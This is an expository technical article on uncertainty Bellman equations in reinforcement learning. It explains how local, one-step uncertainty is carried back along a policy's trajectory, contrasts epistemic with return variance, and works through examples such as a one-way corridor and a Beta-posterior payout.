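# Uncertainty Bellman equations: from one-step novelty to long-horizon value uncertainty

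## What does a novelty score leave out about the future?

An uncertainty Bellman equation is a formula for estimating how unsure a reinforcement learning agent should be about the long-run results of its actions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The environment might be a video game, a building that a robot moves through, or a web page where the agent places advertisements.

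Agents regularly encounter situations that their data cover poorly. A common way to detect this is a novelty score, which is high when the current situation is unlike the agent's past experience. Novelty scores take little compute and are often useful, but they contain no information about where the current situation leads. The score can be low in a familiar situation even when the agent is heading for one it has no data about.

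Much of the research on this problem concerns exploration. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues named the equation in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2018). They wanted agents to seek out the parts of an environment whose value was most uncertain. A safety engineer might use the same estimate to make an agent stop or hand over to a person before it reaches them.

### Values and how an agent learns them

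The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

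Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35; at γ = 0.99 it counts for about 0.90. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy:

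V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. A value depends on the policy as well as the state.

Everything in the sum after the first reward is itself a discounted sum, the one that starts from the next state. The Bellman equation expresses this:

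Q(s,a) = E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there. The equation ties the value of the present to the value of what comes next, so nobody has to enumerate whole futures in order to compute it.

If the agent knew all the probabilities, it could solve for the values directly. Usually it has only a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the textbook account of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which works from such records. After each transition the agent moves its estimate a little way towards a target:

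V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the value estimate toward the target, r + γV(s′). The target includes the agent's current estimate of the next state's value, a practice called bootstrapping. The procedure converges to the correct values under suitable conditions when a table stores one entry per state, but it can diverge with neural networks.

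A small example in Murphy shows how information about a reward spreads through value estimates. Three cells lie in a column with an exit at each end, and leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the agent uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning whose target assumes the next action will be the one with the highest estimated value. In the first episode, the agent happens to leave by the bottom exit, and the estimate for moving down from the third cell becomes 1. The other cells' estimates stay at zero. The second cell's estimate for moving down becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the first cell's becomes 0.81 in the third. The information moves up the column by one cell per episode, even though only the bottom exit gives a reward.

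### Two kinds of uncertainty

The estimates in that example are single numbers, with no indication of how far to trust them. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a prior distribution over the environments it might be in and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability of each possible environment given the data so far.

Suppose a lever pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and every probability is equally plausible at first. After three wins and one loss, the posterior for that probability has mean 0.67 and variance 0.032. After thirty wins and ten losses, the mean is 0.74 and the variance has fallen to 0.0045. More pulls would reduce this variance further, but they wouldn't change the variance of a single pull's result, which is about 0.19 if the lever really pays three times in four.

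More pulls reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or the policy. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, describes epistemic uncertainty as disagreement within the agent's belief. The environments that the data have not ruled out lead to different predictions, and more data would bring those predictions closer together.

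The same idea applies to whole Markov decision processes. Each environment the posterior allows has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so a state's value under a given policy can differ from one environment to another. O'Donoghue and colleagues set out to bound the variance of that value across the posterior.

### What a one-step score computes

After an agent has visited state s n times, the simplest novelty score for that state is 1/n or, in some versions, 1/√n. A hundred visits give scores of 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. These forms make statistical sense because, in standard cases, the posterior variance of a state's average reward falls in proportion to 1/n, and its standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n.

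Counting fails when states are camera images or game screens, because the exact same image rarely occurs twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a novelty score that needs no counts. The method uses a neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each input into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce that list on the inputs the agent has encountered. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is small for inputs similar to those the second network was trained on and tends to be large elsewhere.

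The first test of the idea used images of handwritten digits. Each training set had the same total size and mixed many zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The zeros stood in for states that an agent has visited often. The error on unseen images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, roughly as a count-based novelty score would.

Predicting the output of a fixed random network avoids a problem with predicting the next observation. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next observation will be drawn to anything random, such as a television showing static, because its predictions there never improve. Its score mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The fixed network is deterministic, so the same input always has the same right answer, although some error can still come from training that has not found the best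 fit.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about what the score means. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) objects that it is a distance with no natural unit, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. But Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected error matches the variance among many separately trained networks. This gives the score a statistical meaning, at least in an idealised limit, but the score still describes only the current input.

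In the original experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the novelty score jumped at the moment the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The largest jump in one episode came when the agent handled a torch for the first time, after passing through 17 rooms to reach it.

In those experiments, Burda and colleagues treated the score as an extra reward and trained a value function on it, so the agent could head for novelty several rooms away. With no game reward, agents with a discount factor of 0.999 on the novelty reward found more rooms than agents with 0.99. When the game's own rewards were added, however, the higher discount factor hurt exploration. So in 2018, TD learning could already pass novelty back to earlier states. But it passed back a sum of bonuses, and it is not obvious that such a sum measures how unsure the agent should be about its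 future reward.

### The corridor

In a simple example, an agent's policy is to walk along a 20-step corridor and enter the room at the end. The agent knows the corridor very well from thousands of earlier runs, but the operators ended every run at the room's threshold, so nobody has any data from inside the room. After 12 steps, with 8 left before the room, the agent passes through a one-way door, which closes behind it. The corridor gives no reward, and each step leads to the next with certainty.

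The value on entering the room has a posterior variance of 100. For example, the room could be worth either +10 or −10 with equal probability. Both values are 10 away from the mean of zero, and 10 squared is 100. This uncertainty is epistemic because one visit would resolve it.

| Steps taken | Position | Novelty score | Can the agent turn back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the corridor | 0 | Yes |
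| 11 | Last step before the door | 0 | Yes |
| 12 | Door, now closed | 0 | No |
| 19 | Last step before the room | 0 | No |
| 20 | The room | High | No |

A count-based score of 1/n never reaches zero, but after ten thousand visits it is 0.0001, which can safely be treated as zero. A rule that stops the agent when the score is high will stop it in the room, 9 steps after the last moment when stopping could have kept it out. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the score is effectively zero throughout the corridor.

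The average of +10 and −10 is zero, so the agent's value estimate is zero for every state in the corridor. A second, equally familiar corridor leading to a room known to be empty would have the same value estimates and novelty scores. The agent could not use either measure to tell the corridors apart, even though only the first leads to a gamble it cannot undo.

They differ in how uncertain their values are, and this depends on the policy. If the agent planned to turn round after ten steps, it would have nothing to be unsure about because it would never reach the room, even though the corridor states and their visit counts would be the same. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) calls one-step uncertainty myopic and contrasts it with value uncertainty. Its example is a chain of states in which all the data come from an agent that always took action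 a. If we then evaluate a policy that takes an untried action, b, in the third state, the first two states and what happens in them are as familiar as before, but their values under the new policy depend on what b does.

In the corridor, applying the novelty score to states a few steps ahead would work only if the look-ahead were long enough to reach the room. At the last step before the door, the room is nine steps away, so a look-ahead of five steps would still return zero, and nine is the minimum that would work. Someone would have to know the layout to choose that number. If transitions were random, the agent would also have to weight many possible futures by their probabilities, with no obvious point at which to stop. The Bellman equation already deals with both difficulties for rewards.

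Recent work on exploration treats the need to look beyond local novelty as established. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) start from a local novelty signal much like random network distillation, and argue that even a well-behaved local estimate is not enough unless the agent can propagate it reliably over time. The case for stopping needs more argument, because novelty can also be high where nothing is at stake. A new poster in the corridor will raise the score sharply, but the right action is still to keep walking. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies when asking for advice is worthwhile, makes the general point that an unseen state may have one obviously best action, while a familiar state may still present a difficult choice.

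Part of that objection also applies to uncertainty about the future. A variance of 100 is a reason to stop at the door only if the agent can turn back and what it learns about the room might change its decision. The room may also turn out to be worth +10, which an agent that always turns back would miss.

This leaves the mathematical question of how an agent can carry the room's uncertainty back along the corridor, so that each state has a number for how unsure the agent should be about what follows from there. Even with a good answer, a practical question would remain, which is whether that number, available before the agent reaches the door, would give better grounds for stopping or calling for help than a novelty score that rises only in the room.

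## What is uncertainty about a value, and how does it differ from variable outcomes?

The corridor example assumed that the room was worth either +10 or −10. In a realistic problem, the agent isn't given the possible values. It has to work out from its record of transitions which environments are still plausible, and how much the value of a state differs between them. It also has to keep this spread separate from the variation in rewards between runs.

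### One value function for each plausible environment

Take an environment small enough for a table, with known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. For each state and action, the agent counts how often each next state followed. The usual way to turn these counts into a posterior is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one parameter for each possible next state, α₁, α₂ and so on. Whenever the agent sees a transition to state j, it adds 1 to αⱼ, and that is the whole update. If α₀ is the sum of the parameters, the probability of moving to state j has posterior mean αⱼ/α₀ and posterior variance

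αⱼ(α₀ − αⱼ) / [α₀²(α₀ + 1)]

Dearden, Friedman and Andre showed in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (2013, originally 1999) that the posterior over the whole environment stays this simple if the prior treats every state-action pair separately, a condition they call parameter independence. This is restrictive because a robot whose wheels slip on one tile will probably slip on the next, and a table of independent Dirichlets can't represent that.

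The agent can now draw a complete environment from the posterior by drawing one list of probabilities for each state and action. In that environment everything is known, so the agent can solve the ordinary Bellman equation for its policy π and get a value function, V^{π,p}(s), where p stands for the sampled transition probabilities. If it repeats this for N environments, it has N values for every state. Their variance is an estimate of

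U(s) = Var_p[V^{π,p}(s)]

which is the posterior variance of the value, and the quantity that Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, set out to compute. Each of the N values is already an average over all the random outcomes in its own environment. Good or bad luck in a single run has therefore dropped out before the agent compares them.

The policy here is the same in every sampled environment. Dearden and colleagues wanted to choose actions, so they solved each sampled environment for its best policy. The spread of the resulting values reflects uncertainty about how well the agent could do if it acted optimally. Someone deciding whether to interrupt an agent wants to know about the value of the policy it will actually follow.

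This variance shrinks with data, but a visit count doesn't determine how quickly. *EUBRL* proves that the variance of a Dirichlet posterior falls at least as fast as 1/n and no faster than 1/n². Suppose an action has two possible next states, the prior is uniform, and the agent has tried the action 100 times. If each next state followed 50 times, the posterior variance of the transition probability is about 0.0024. If the same state followed all 100 times, it is about 0.00009, roughly 26 times smaller. A count-based novelty score of 1/n is 0.01 in both cases. If the two next states have the same known value, uncertainty about which one follows adds nothing to the uncertainty about value.

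### What the samples cost

Evaluating a fixed policy in one environment with S states means solving S linear equations, which takes on the order of S³ operations by the standard direct method. That is about 260,000 operations for 64 states and a trillion for 10,000. The agent has to do this N times, and repeat all N calculations whenever new data change the posterior.

Dearden and colleagues judged the naive version "clearly too expensive" and tried some shortcuts. One kept the old sampled environments and reweighted them, giving more weight to those in which the latest transition was likely. Another, which they called repair, redrew only the probabilities for the state and action just visited, then updated the values that depend on them. In a 56-state maze, solving freshly drawn environments gave the best results but took about ten times as much computation as repair. Reweighting ran about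 twice as fast as fresh sampling but did not converge on every trial.

Using very few samples doesn't work well either, because the variance estimate becomes imprecise. If the values are roughly bell-shaped across environments, the standard error of a variance estimated from N samples is about √(2/(N − 1)) times the variance itself, which is 71% with five samples, 32% with twenty and 14% with a hundred. Neural networks make each sample harder to produce. In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), every sample is a separately trained model of the environment with its own trained value network.

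### A formula in place of the samples

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, approximate the variance of value estimates without sampling. They call the epistemic part of the variance parametric and the aleatoric part internal. Internal variance is how much the total reward varies when the same policy is run many times under one fixed model. If the model is instead estimated many times from different data, and the total reward is averaged over many runs under each estimate, parametric variance is how much those averages differ.

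The values can be calculated from the estimated transition matrix P and the estimated rewards R as Y = XR, where X = (I − γP)⁻¹. The entry Xᵢⱼ is the expected discounted number of visits to state j for an agent that starts in state i. Errors in R change the values proportionally, but errors in P don't, because of the matrix inverse. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and continues after each step with probability p, so that its value is 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9, if p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the value is either 3.6 or 10, with a mean of 6.8. Plugging in the average p of 0.9 gives only 5.3, so uncertainty about transitions biases the estimate as well as spreading it out.

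Mannor and colleagues expanded the values in powers of the estimation error and dropped everything above second order. For the variance of the estimated value in state i, the result amounts to

Var[Y(i)] ≈ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ² Wⱼ

where Wⱼ is the error that limited data at state j introduce into a one-step calculation there. With known rewards and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, Wⱼ is γ² times the variance of the next state's value, divided by the number of observations at j. A poorly sampled state therefore contributes a lot only if the policy is likely to visit it and if its possible next states differ in value. This is already a way of measuring uncertainty locally and adding it up over the states a policy will reach, although it takes the form of a matrix formula and not a recursion.

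They tested the formula on a mail-order clothing company's records, which covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Each of the 64 states summarized a customer's purchase history, and the action was to mail a catalogue or not. The discount factor was 0.98 per mailing. On the full data, the average value across states was $28.54. They then split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated the value separately from each part. The estimates varied noticeably for a model with only 64 states, with a standard deviation of $0.97 and 95% of them between $26.59 and $30.49.

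Using just one part of the data, the formula estimated that spread fairly accurately. The full-data value fell within one predicted standard deviation about 69% of the time and within two about 96% of the time, close to the 68% and 95% that a normal distribution implies. At a discount factor of 0.996, the figures fell to 63% and 92%, which Mannor and colleagues attributed to the higher-order terms they had dropped.

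The formula has two restrictions that matter for an agent in unfamiliar territory. First, it applies only to a policy chosen independently of the data, because an optimised policy tends to favour actions whose estimates are too high by chance. When Mannor and colleagues optimised the mailing policy on 1% of the data, they overestimated its value by about 6.3% of the true optimum. Evaluating the policy on separate data removes this bias. Second, the formula divides by the number of observations, so it requires at least one for every state and action the policy uses. There are no observations from the room at the end of the corridor, so the answer there has to come from the prior. For untried actions, Mannor and colleagues give a Bayesian version of the formula with Dirichlet posteriors.

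### An action that pays 100 or nothing

In the smallest useful example, a single action gives a reward of 100 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, and then the episode ends. With two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to the Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Each observed reward of 100 adds 1 to the first parameter, and each observed reward of 0 adds 1 to the second.

Suppose the posterior over p is Beta(2,2), which has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. The value of the action is 100p, so the posterior variance of the value is 100² × 0.05 = 500. For any given p, the variance of a single payout is 100² × p(1 − p). The posterior average of p(1 − p) is 0.2, so the expected variance of a payout is 100² × 0.2 = 2,000.

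The law of total variance connects these two numbers. If G is the next payout, then

Var(G) = Var(E[G | environment]) + E[Var(G | environment)]

The first term on the right is the posterior variance of the value, and the second is the expected variance of the return. Their sum is the variance of the next payout for someone who doesn't know p. Here is how the two terms change as the agent collects equal numbers of wins and losses.

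| Posterior | Further tries | Variance of the value | Expected return variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Beta(12,12) | 20 | 100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| Beta(52,52) | 100 | 24 | 2,476 | 2,500 |
| Beta(502,502) | 1,000 | 2 | 2,498 | 2,500 |

After 100 further tries, the agent has a much better idea of what the action is worth, and the standard deviation of the value has fallen from about 22 to about 5. The total hasn't changed, because the next payout is 100 with a probability equal to the posterior mean, which is one half in every row, and the variance of a single payout depends only on that probability. Anyone who monitored only the total would therefore not see that the agent had learned anything.

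The total variance can rise even as the agent learns. An agent that starts from Beta(1,4) expects to win one time in five. Its total variance is 1,600, and the variance of its value is 267. After it sees 51 wins and 48 losses, its posterior is Beta(52,52). The total variance rises to 2,500, and the variance of the value falls to 24.

We can also use the example to check Mannor and colleagues' formula. With two wins, two losses and no other information, the classical version divides 2,500 by four observations and gives 625, while the exact Bayesian answer is 500. With 52 wins and 52 losses, both are about 24. The approximation is least accurate when there is little data, which is when an agent most needs to know how uncertain it is.

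### Two recursions that look alike

Return variance has a Bellman equation of its own, and it is much older than the uncertainty Bellman equation. *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) traces the systematic study of reward variance in these models to Mandl, Jaquette and Sobel. The equation comes from Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Let D(s) be the variance of the discounted return from state s, under a fixed policy in one fixed environment with transition probabilities p. Then

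D(s) = Var_p[r + γV(s′)] + γ² E_p[D(s′)]

The first term is the variance from the next step, which arises because some next states are worth more than others. The second is the variance from the steps after that. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The equation applies the law of total variance again, this time conditioning on the next state instead of the environment.

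In one of Sobel's examples, the discount factor is 0.5. From state 3, the agent moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays where it is, with no reward in either case. State 1 gives a reward of 10 at every step forever, so its value is 20. The value of state 3 is 10/3. The discounted value of the next state is therefore 10 with probability 0.2 and 5/3 with probability 0.8, which has a variance of 11.1. The return from state 1 has no variance, so the variance of the return from state 3 is D(3) = 11.1 + 0.5² × 0.8 × D(3), which gives D(3) = 13.9. All the probabilities are known, so none of this variance is epistemic.

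In the general form that Luis and colleagues give, an uncertainty Bellman equation has the same structure:

U(s) = local uncertainty at s + γ² E_p̄[U(s′)]

Here p̄ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. The equations differ in the local term and in the model used to average over next states.

| | Sobel's equation | Uncertainty Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|
| Local term | Spread of next-step outcomes in one environment | Doubt about the average next-step outcome, due to limited data |
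| Model for the next state | Transition probabilities of that environment | Posterior mean transition probabilities |
| With unlimited data | Settles at the environment's own noise | Falls to zero |
| Deterministic but unexplored environment, deterministic policy | Zero in every possible environment | Can be large |

Replacing p with p̄ in Sobel's equation is not enough to measure uncertainty about the value, because, as Luis and colleagues point out, p̄ mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Even if every plausible environment is deterministic, their average looks random wherever their next states differ, because it assigns some probability to each of those states. In the payout example, p̄ gives a win a probability of one half in every row of the table, so the equation would return the total variance, 2,500, each time. The local term has to change too, and the various uncertainty Bellman equations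 differ mainly in how they define it.

Sobel also noticed that variances are awkward to optimise. An agent can't minimise return variance by comparing only the variances of the next states, because the gaps between their mean values also count. Sobel constructed a case with two policies that both have zero variance from every state. When the agent takes one random step before following either policy, the variance is four times as large for one policy as for the other, because the values of the two possible next states differ more under that policy.

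### What distributional reinforcement learning estimates

Distributional reinforcement learning methods learn the whole distribution of returns from each state, whereas ordinary TD learning estimates only the mean. They rely on a relation already present in Sobel's paper, which is that the return from a state has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus γ times the return from a randomly drawn next state. Many modern versions represent the distribution by its quantiles, such as the levels that 10%, 20% or 30% of returns fall below.

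For the action that pays 100 half the time, a well-trained distributional agent would predict returns of 0 and 100 with equal probability. More data would make the predicted distribution more accurate, but not narrower. The policy's own randomness may also widen the distribution, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists it as a source of aleatoric uncertainty alongside random rewards and transitions. An agent that sometimes picks actions at random can therefore have a high return variance even in an environment with no noise.

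Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, draw the distinction using two random variables. Z is the return from a single run. V is the mean return, which is fixed in any one environment but uncertain to an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. They call V the epistemic value. More data reduces the uncertainty about V on average but doesn't change the spread of Z.

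The words "on average" are needed because a surprising result can make an agent less sure. If the posterior for the same action is Beta(1,9), the variance of the value is 82. A win raises it to 124 and a loss lowers it to 69. Since the agent expects to lose nine times in ten, the expected variance after one more try falls to about 74.

Schmitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with confusing the two variables using the upper confidence bound rule. Under this rule, an agent chooses the action with the highest plausible value, which is its estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. A margin based on uncertainty about V shrinks as the agent tries the action, so the agent moves on once it knows enough. If the margin is based on the spread of Z instead, the agent keeps choosing the noisiest action indefinitely.

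A learned return distribution can still help estimate the epistemic value. Schmitt and colleagues use one as the statistical model of the data, derive an approximate posterior over the network's parameters from it, and examine how the predicted mean varies across that posterior. They warn that an agent that models only the rewards of the next few steps plus a bootstrapped estimate of the rest captures the epistemic uncertainty of those steps but ignores the uncertainty in the bootstrapped estimate. In the corridor, all the uncertainty is in that estimate.

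Another approach is to train several distributional agents and measure how much they disagree. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of each predicted quantile across the agents, averaged over the quantiles. This measure shrinks with data, but it isn't the posterior variance of the value. Suppose an action returns 100 with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in another, and otherwise returns 0. The mean returns are 40 and 60, but at every quantile level between 0.4 and 0.6, the return is 0 in the first environment and 100 in the second. With perfect samples from the Beta(2,2) posterior, the quantile measure is about 1,286, while the variance of the value is 500. Under Beta(52,52), they are about 276 and 24. The quantile measure falls roughly as 1/√n, so a threshold suited to one measure would be far off for the other.

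Disagreement between value estimates is also not always epistemic. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) applies the law of total variance to a network with several value outputs, but it describes the split as purely algebraic and does not claim that the outputs are samples from a posterior. In its experiments, the outputs learned from shared targets and became nearly identical, with a variance between them of around 10⁻⁷, and the method used visit counts for its epistemic signal instead.

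### Stopping on the wrong variance

Suppose an agent takes the 100-or-nothing action every day, and its operators have told it to stop and call a person whenever the return variance exceeds 1,000. It will call on the first day, when the expected return variance is 2,000, again after 100 tries, when it is 2,476, and every day after that. The person can't help, because the outcome is random and everyone already knows the odds. The operators would probably soon switch off the rule or ignore it.

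By contrast, a rule that stops the agent when the variance of the value exceeds 100 triggers at the start, when the variance is 500, but no longer triggers after about 20 tries if wins and losses come equally often. It can trigger again if the agent later faces an action it knows little about.

The return-variance rule also fails in the corridor's most important case. The room is worth either +10 or −10, but both possible environments are deterministic, so the return variance is zero in each and no threshold above zero would stop the agent at the door. A rule based on total variance would do slightly better, since the total variance is 100 on entering the room. But the operators would have to set the threshold below 100 to stop the agent there, and the familiar noisy action, with a total variance of 2,500, would then trigger the rule every day, indefinitely.

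Return variance is still useful. Mannor and colleagues note that internal variance hardly matters to a company with over a million customers, because it averages out, but matters a great deal to somebody with a single investment portfolio. An operator might reasonably refuse a one-off gamble with well-known odds if the bad outcome were serious enough. That is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and calling a person or collecting more data won't make the gamble less variable.

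Which variance to control also depends on the application. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) compares an estimator that tracks how value estimates fluctuate along the agent's trajectories with one that measures how much they disagree when the data are resampled. In a simulated world with a high-variance region, penalising either one cut the variance of returns by 40 to 50% with little change in the mean. In a manufacturing case study dominated by sensor noise, the trajectory-based estimator worked better. The paper suggests resampling when data are sparse or conditions are changing, which is also when an agent would gain most from asking for help.

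## How does the uncertainty Bellman equation carry local uncertainty backwards?

An agent that samples environments from its posterior has to solve each one to estimate how much its values vary. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead compute a local uncertainty for each state and action, then solve a single Bellman equation with these uncertainties in place of rewards. The solution is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the value. This bound is sometimes very loose, and the derivation shows why.

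### From one sampled environment to an inequality

The derivation concerns episodes of H steps without discounting. The agent draws mean rewards μ̂ and transition probabilities P̂ from the posterior. In that environment, the values under policy π satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation

Q̂(s,a) = μ̂(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P̂(s′|s,a) Q̂(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and next actions a′, and all values after the last step are zero. Working backwards from the last step gives one sample of Q̂, and the aim is to bound its variance across the posterior.

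O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. An environment that allows revisits can be "unrolled" by treating, for example, a room at step 3 and the same room at step 7 as different states. They also assume that every mean reward lies between −R_max and R_max for some known R_max, so no value can be further from zero than Q_max = H × R_max.

The proof also relies on two independence conditions, which Zhou, Li and Wang (2019) state in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*. The agent's uncertainty about one state must be independent of its uncertainty about any other, and its uncertainty about rewards must be independent of its uncertainty about transitions. Unrolling makes the first condition harder to satisfy, because the agent has the same mistaken belief about a room at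 step 3 and at step 7.

Under these conditions, the reward at (s,a) is independent of everything that follows, so its variance separates from the rest:

Var Q̂(s,a) = Var μ̂(s,a) + Var[Σ π(a′|s′) P̂(s′|s,a) Q̂(s′,a′)]

To deal with the sum, let P̄ be the posterior mean of P̂, and multiply and divide each term by P̄(s′|s,a). The weights π(a′|s′)P̄(s′|s,a) add up to 1, so the sum is now a weighted average of the quantities P̂Q̂/P̄. By Jensen's inequality, the variance of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the variances. The last term is therefore no larger than

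Σ π(a′|s′) P̄(s′|s,a) × Var[P̂(s′|s,a) Q̂(s′,a′)] / P̄(s′|s,a)²

What remains is the variance of a product. Since no state recurs, the value at s′ depends only on later states and is independent of the probability of getting there. For independent quantities,

Var[P̂Q̂] = Var[P̂] × E[Q̂²] + P̄² × Var[Q̂]

and E[Q̂²] can't exceed Q_max². Putting the pieces together gives the inequality that O'Donoghue and colleagues call Lemma 1:

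Var Q̂(s,a) ≤ ν(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P̄(s′|s,a) Var Q̂(s′,a′)

with the local uncertainty

ν(s,a) = Var μ̂(s,a) + Q_max² Σ Var P̂(s′|s,a) / P̄(s′|s,a)

The agent can calculate ν from its posterior for a single state and action, and all it needs to know about later states is the bound Q_max. Each ratio in the sum is at most 1, even when a transition is very unlikely and the divisor P̄ is close to zero, because the variance of a probability is never larger than its mean times one minus its mean.

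### Why the solution is an upper bound

The uncertainty Bellman equation turns the inequality into an equality:

U(s,a) = ν(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P̄(s′|s,a) U(s′,a′)

After the last step, U and the variance of Q̂ are both zero. Suppose U is at least as large as the variance at every state the agent could reach next. Averaging larger numbers with the same weights gives a larger average, so by Lemma 1, U is at least as large as the variance at the current state too. The argument repeats one step at a time back to the start of the episode. The solution is also unique, because each step's U follows from the next step's.

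The equation has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, so we can read U as the value function of a second decision process, which Luis and colleagues call the uncertainty MDP. In this process, the agent follows the same policy, moves according to the posterior mean transition probabilities, and collects ν as its reward at each step. U(s,a) is then the expected total local uncertainty from (s,a) to the end of the episode. In a discounted problem, γ² multiplies the term for the next state.

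In the corridor example, all transitions are known and the only uncertain reward is the +10 or −10 in the room, so ν is 100 in the room and 0 everywhere else. The novelty score was zero whether or not the agent's policy was to enter the room. Without discounting, U is 100 at every step of the corridor if the policy is to enter the room, and 0 throughout if it is to turn round after ten steps.

The bound is exact in the corridor because each step leads to the next with certainty. Suppose instead that a junction leads to the uncertain room with a known probability of 0.1, and otherwise to an empty room worth zero. The value at the junction is 0.1 × 10 = 1 or 0.1 × (−10) = −1, so its variance is 1. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. This is too large because the equation relies on Jensen's inequality, which ignores the reduction in variance from averaging two independent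 values. Mannor and colleagues' matrix formula avoids the problem here because it squares the probability of reaching the room. But their formula is an approximation, whereas U is guaranteed not to be too small when the assumptions hold.

### Where the visit counts went

O'Donoghue and colleagues also relate ν to the number of visits, n, to a state and action. If the posterior variance of the mean reward is at most σ_r²/n, where σ_r² is the variance of a single reward, and the transition probabilities have a Dirichlet prior, then

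ν(s,a) ≤ (σ_r² + Q_max²|S|) / n

where |S| is the number of next states the agent could reach from s by taking a. At each single step, then, the local uncertainty can be a constant multiple of the simplest novelty score, 1/n.

The constant can be large. With ten steps, rewards between −1 and 1, a reward variance of 1 and two possible next states, it is 1 + 10² × 2 = 201. The transition term accounts for 200 of this and grows with the square of the horizon. After 100 visits, the bound on ν is still about 2 at every step.

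### Adding variances and adding standard deviations

Many exploration methods add a reward bonus proportional to the standard deviation of an estimate, and ordinary value learning then passes that bonus back to earlier states. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a small example to show the problem with using standard deviations instead of variances.

An agent chooses between two actions. The first gives one normally distributed reward with variance σ² and ends the episode. The second leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H, so the total reward also has variance σ². The agent knows all the transitions but not the mean rewards, and it has tried each action n times. Its uncertainty about the value of either action is therefore σ²/n.

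For the single reward, the uncertainty Bellman equation gives σ²/n immediately. Each state in the chain has a local uncertainty of σ²/(Hn), and H of these add up to σ²/n, which is also correct. A method that adds standard deviations gives the single reward a bonus of σ/√n. For the chain, it gives

H × σ/√(Hn) = √H × σ/√n

which is too large by a factor of √H. With H = 10, σ = 1 and n = 100, the true standard deviation is 0.1 for both actions, but the chain gets a bonus of 0.32. To bring the two bonuses level, the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward.

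The sum of the standard deviations is too large because independent errors partly cancel. Some of the ten reward estimates will be too high and others too low. Adding standard deviations would be correct only if all ten errors moved together, which the independence assumption rules out. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of paths that pass through a chosen state. It also assumes that the random shocks at different steps are independent, and uses this to derive its own recursion with γ².

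O'Donoghue and colleagues then ran the example with H = 10 and σ = 1, averaging over 500 random seeds. The single reward had a mean of 1 and the chain a mean total of 0, so the single reward was the better choice. One agent used Thompson sampling. For each action, it drew a value from a normal distribution with the estimated value as its mean and U as its variance, then took the action with the highest draw. The other agent added up standard deviations along the chain as a bonus and chose the action with the highest estimate plus bonus. The agent using U soon settled on the better action. The bonus agent took much longer and had significantly higher regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy).

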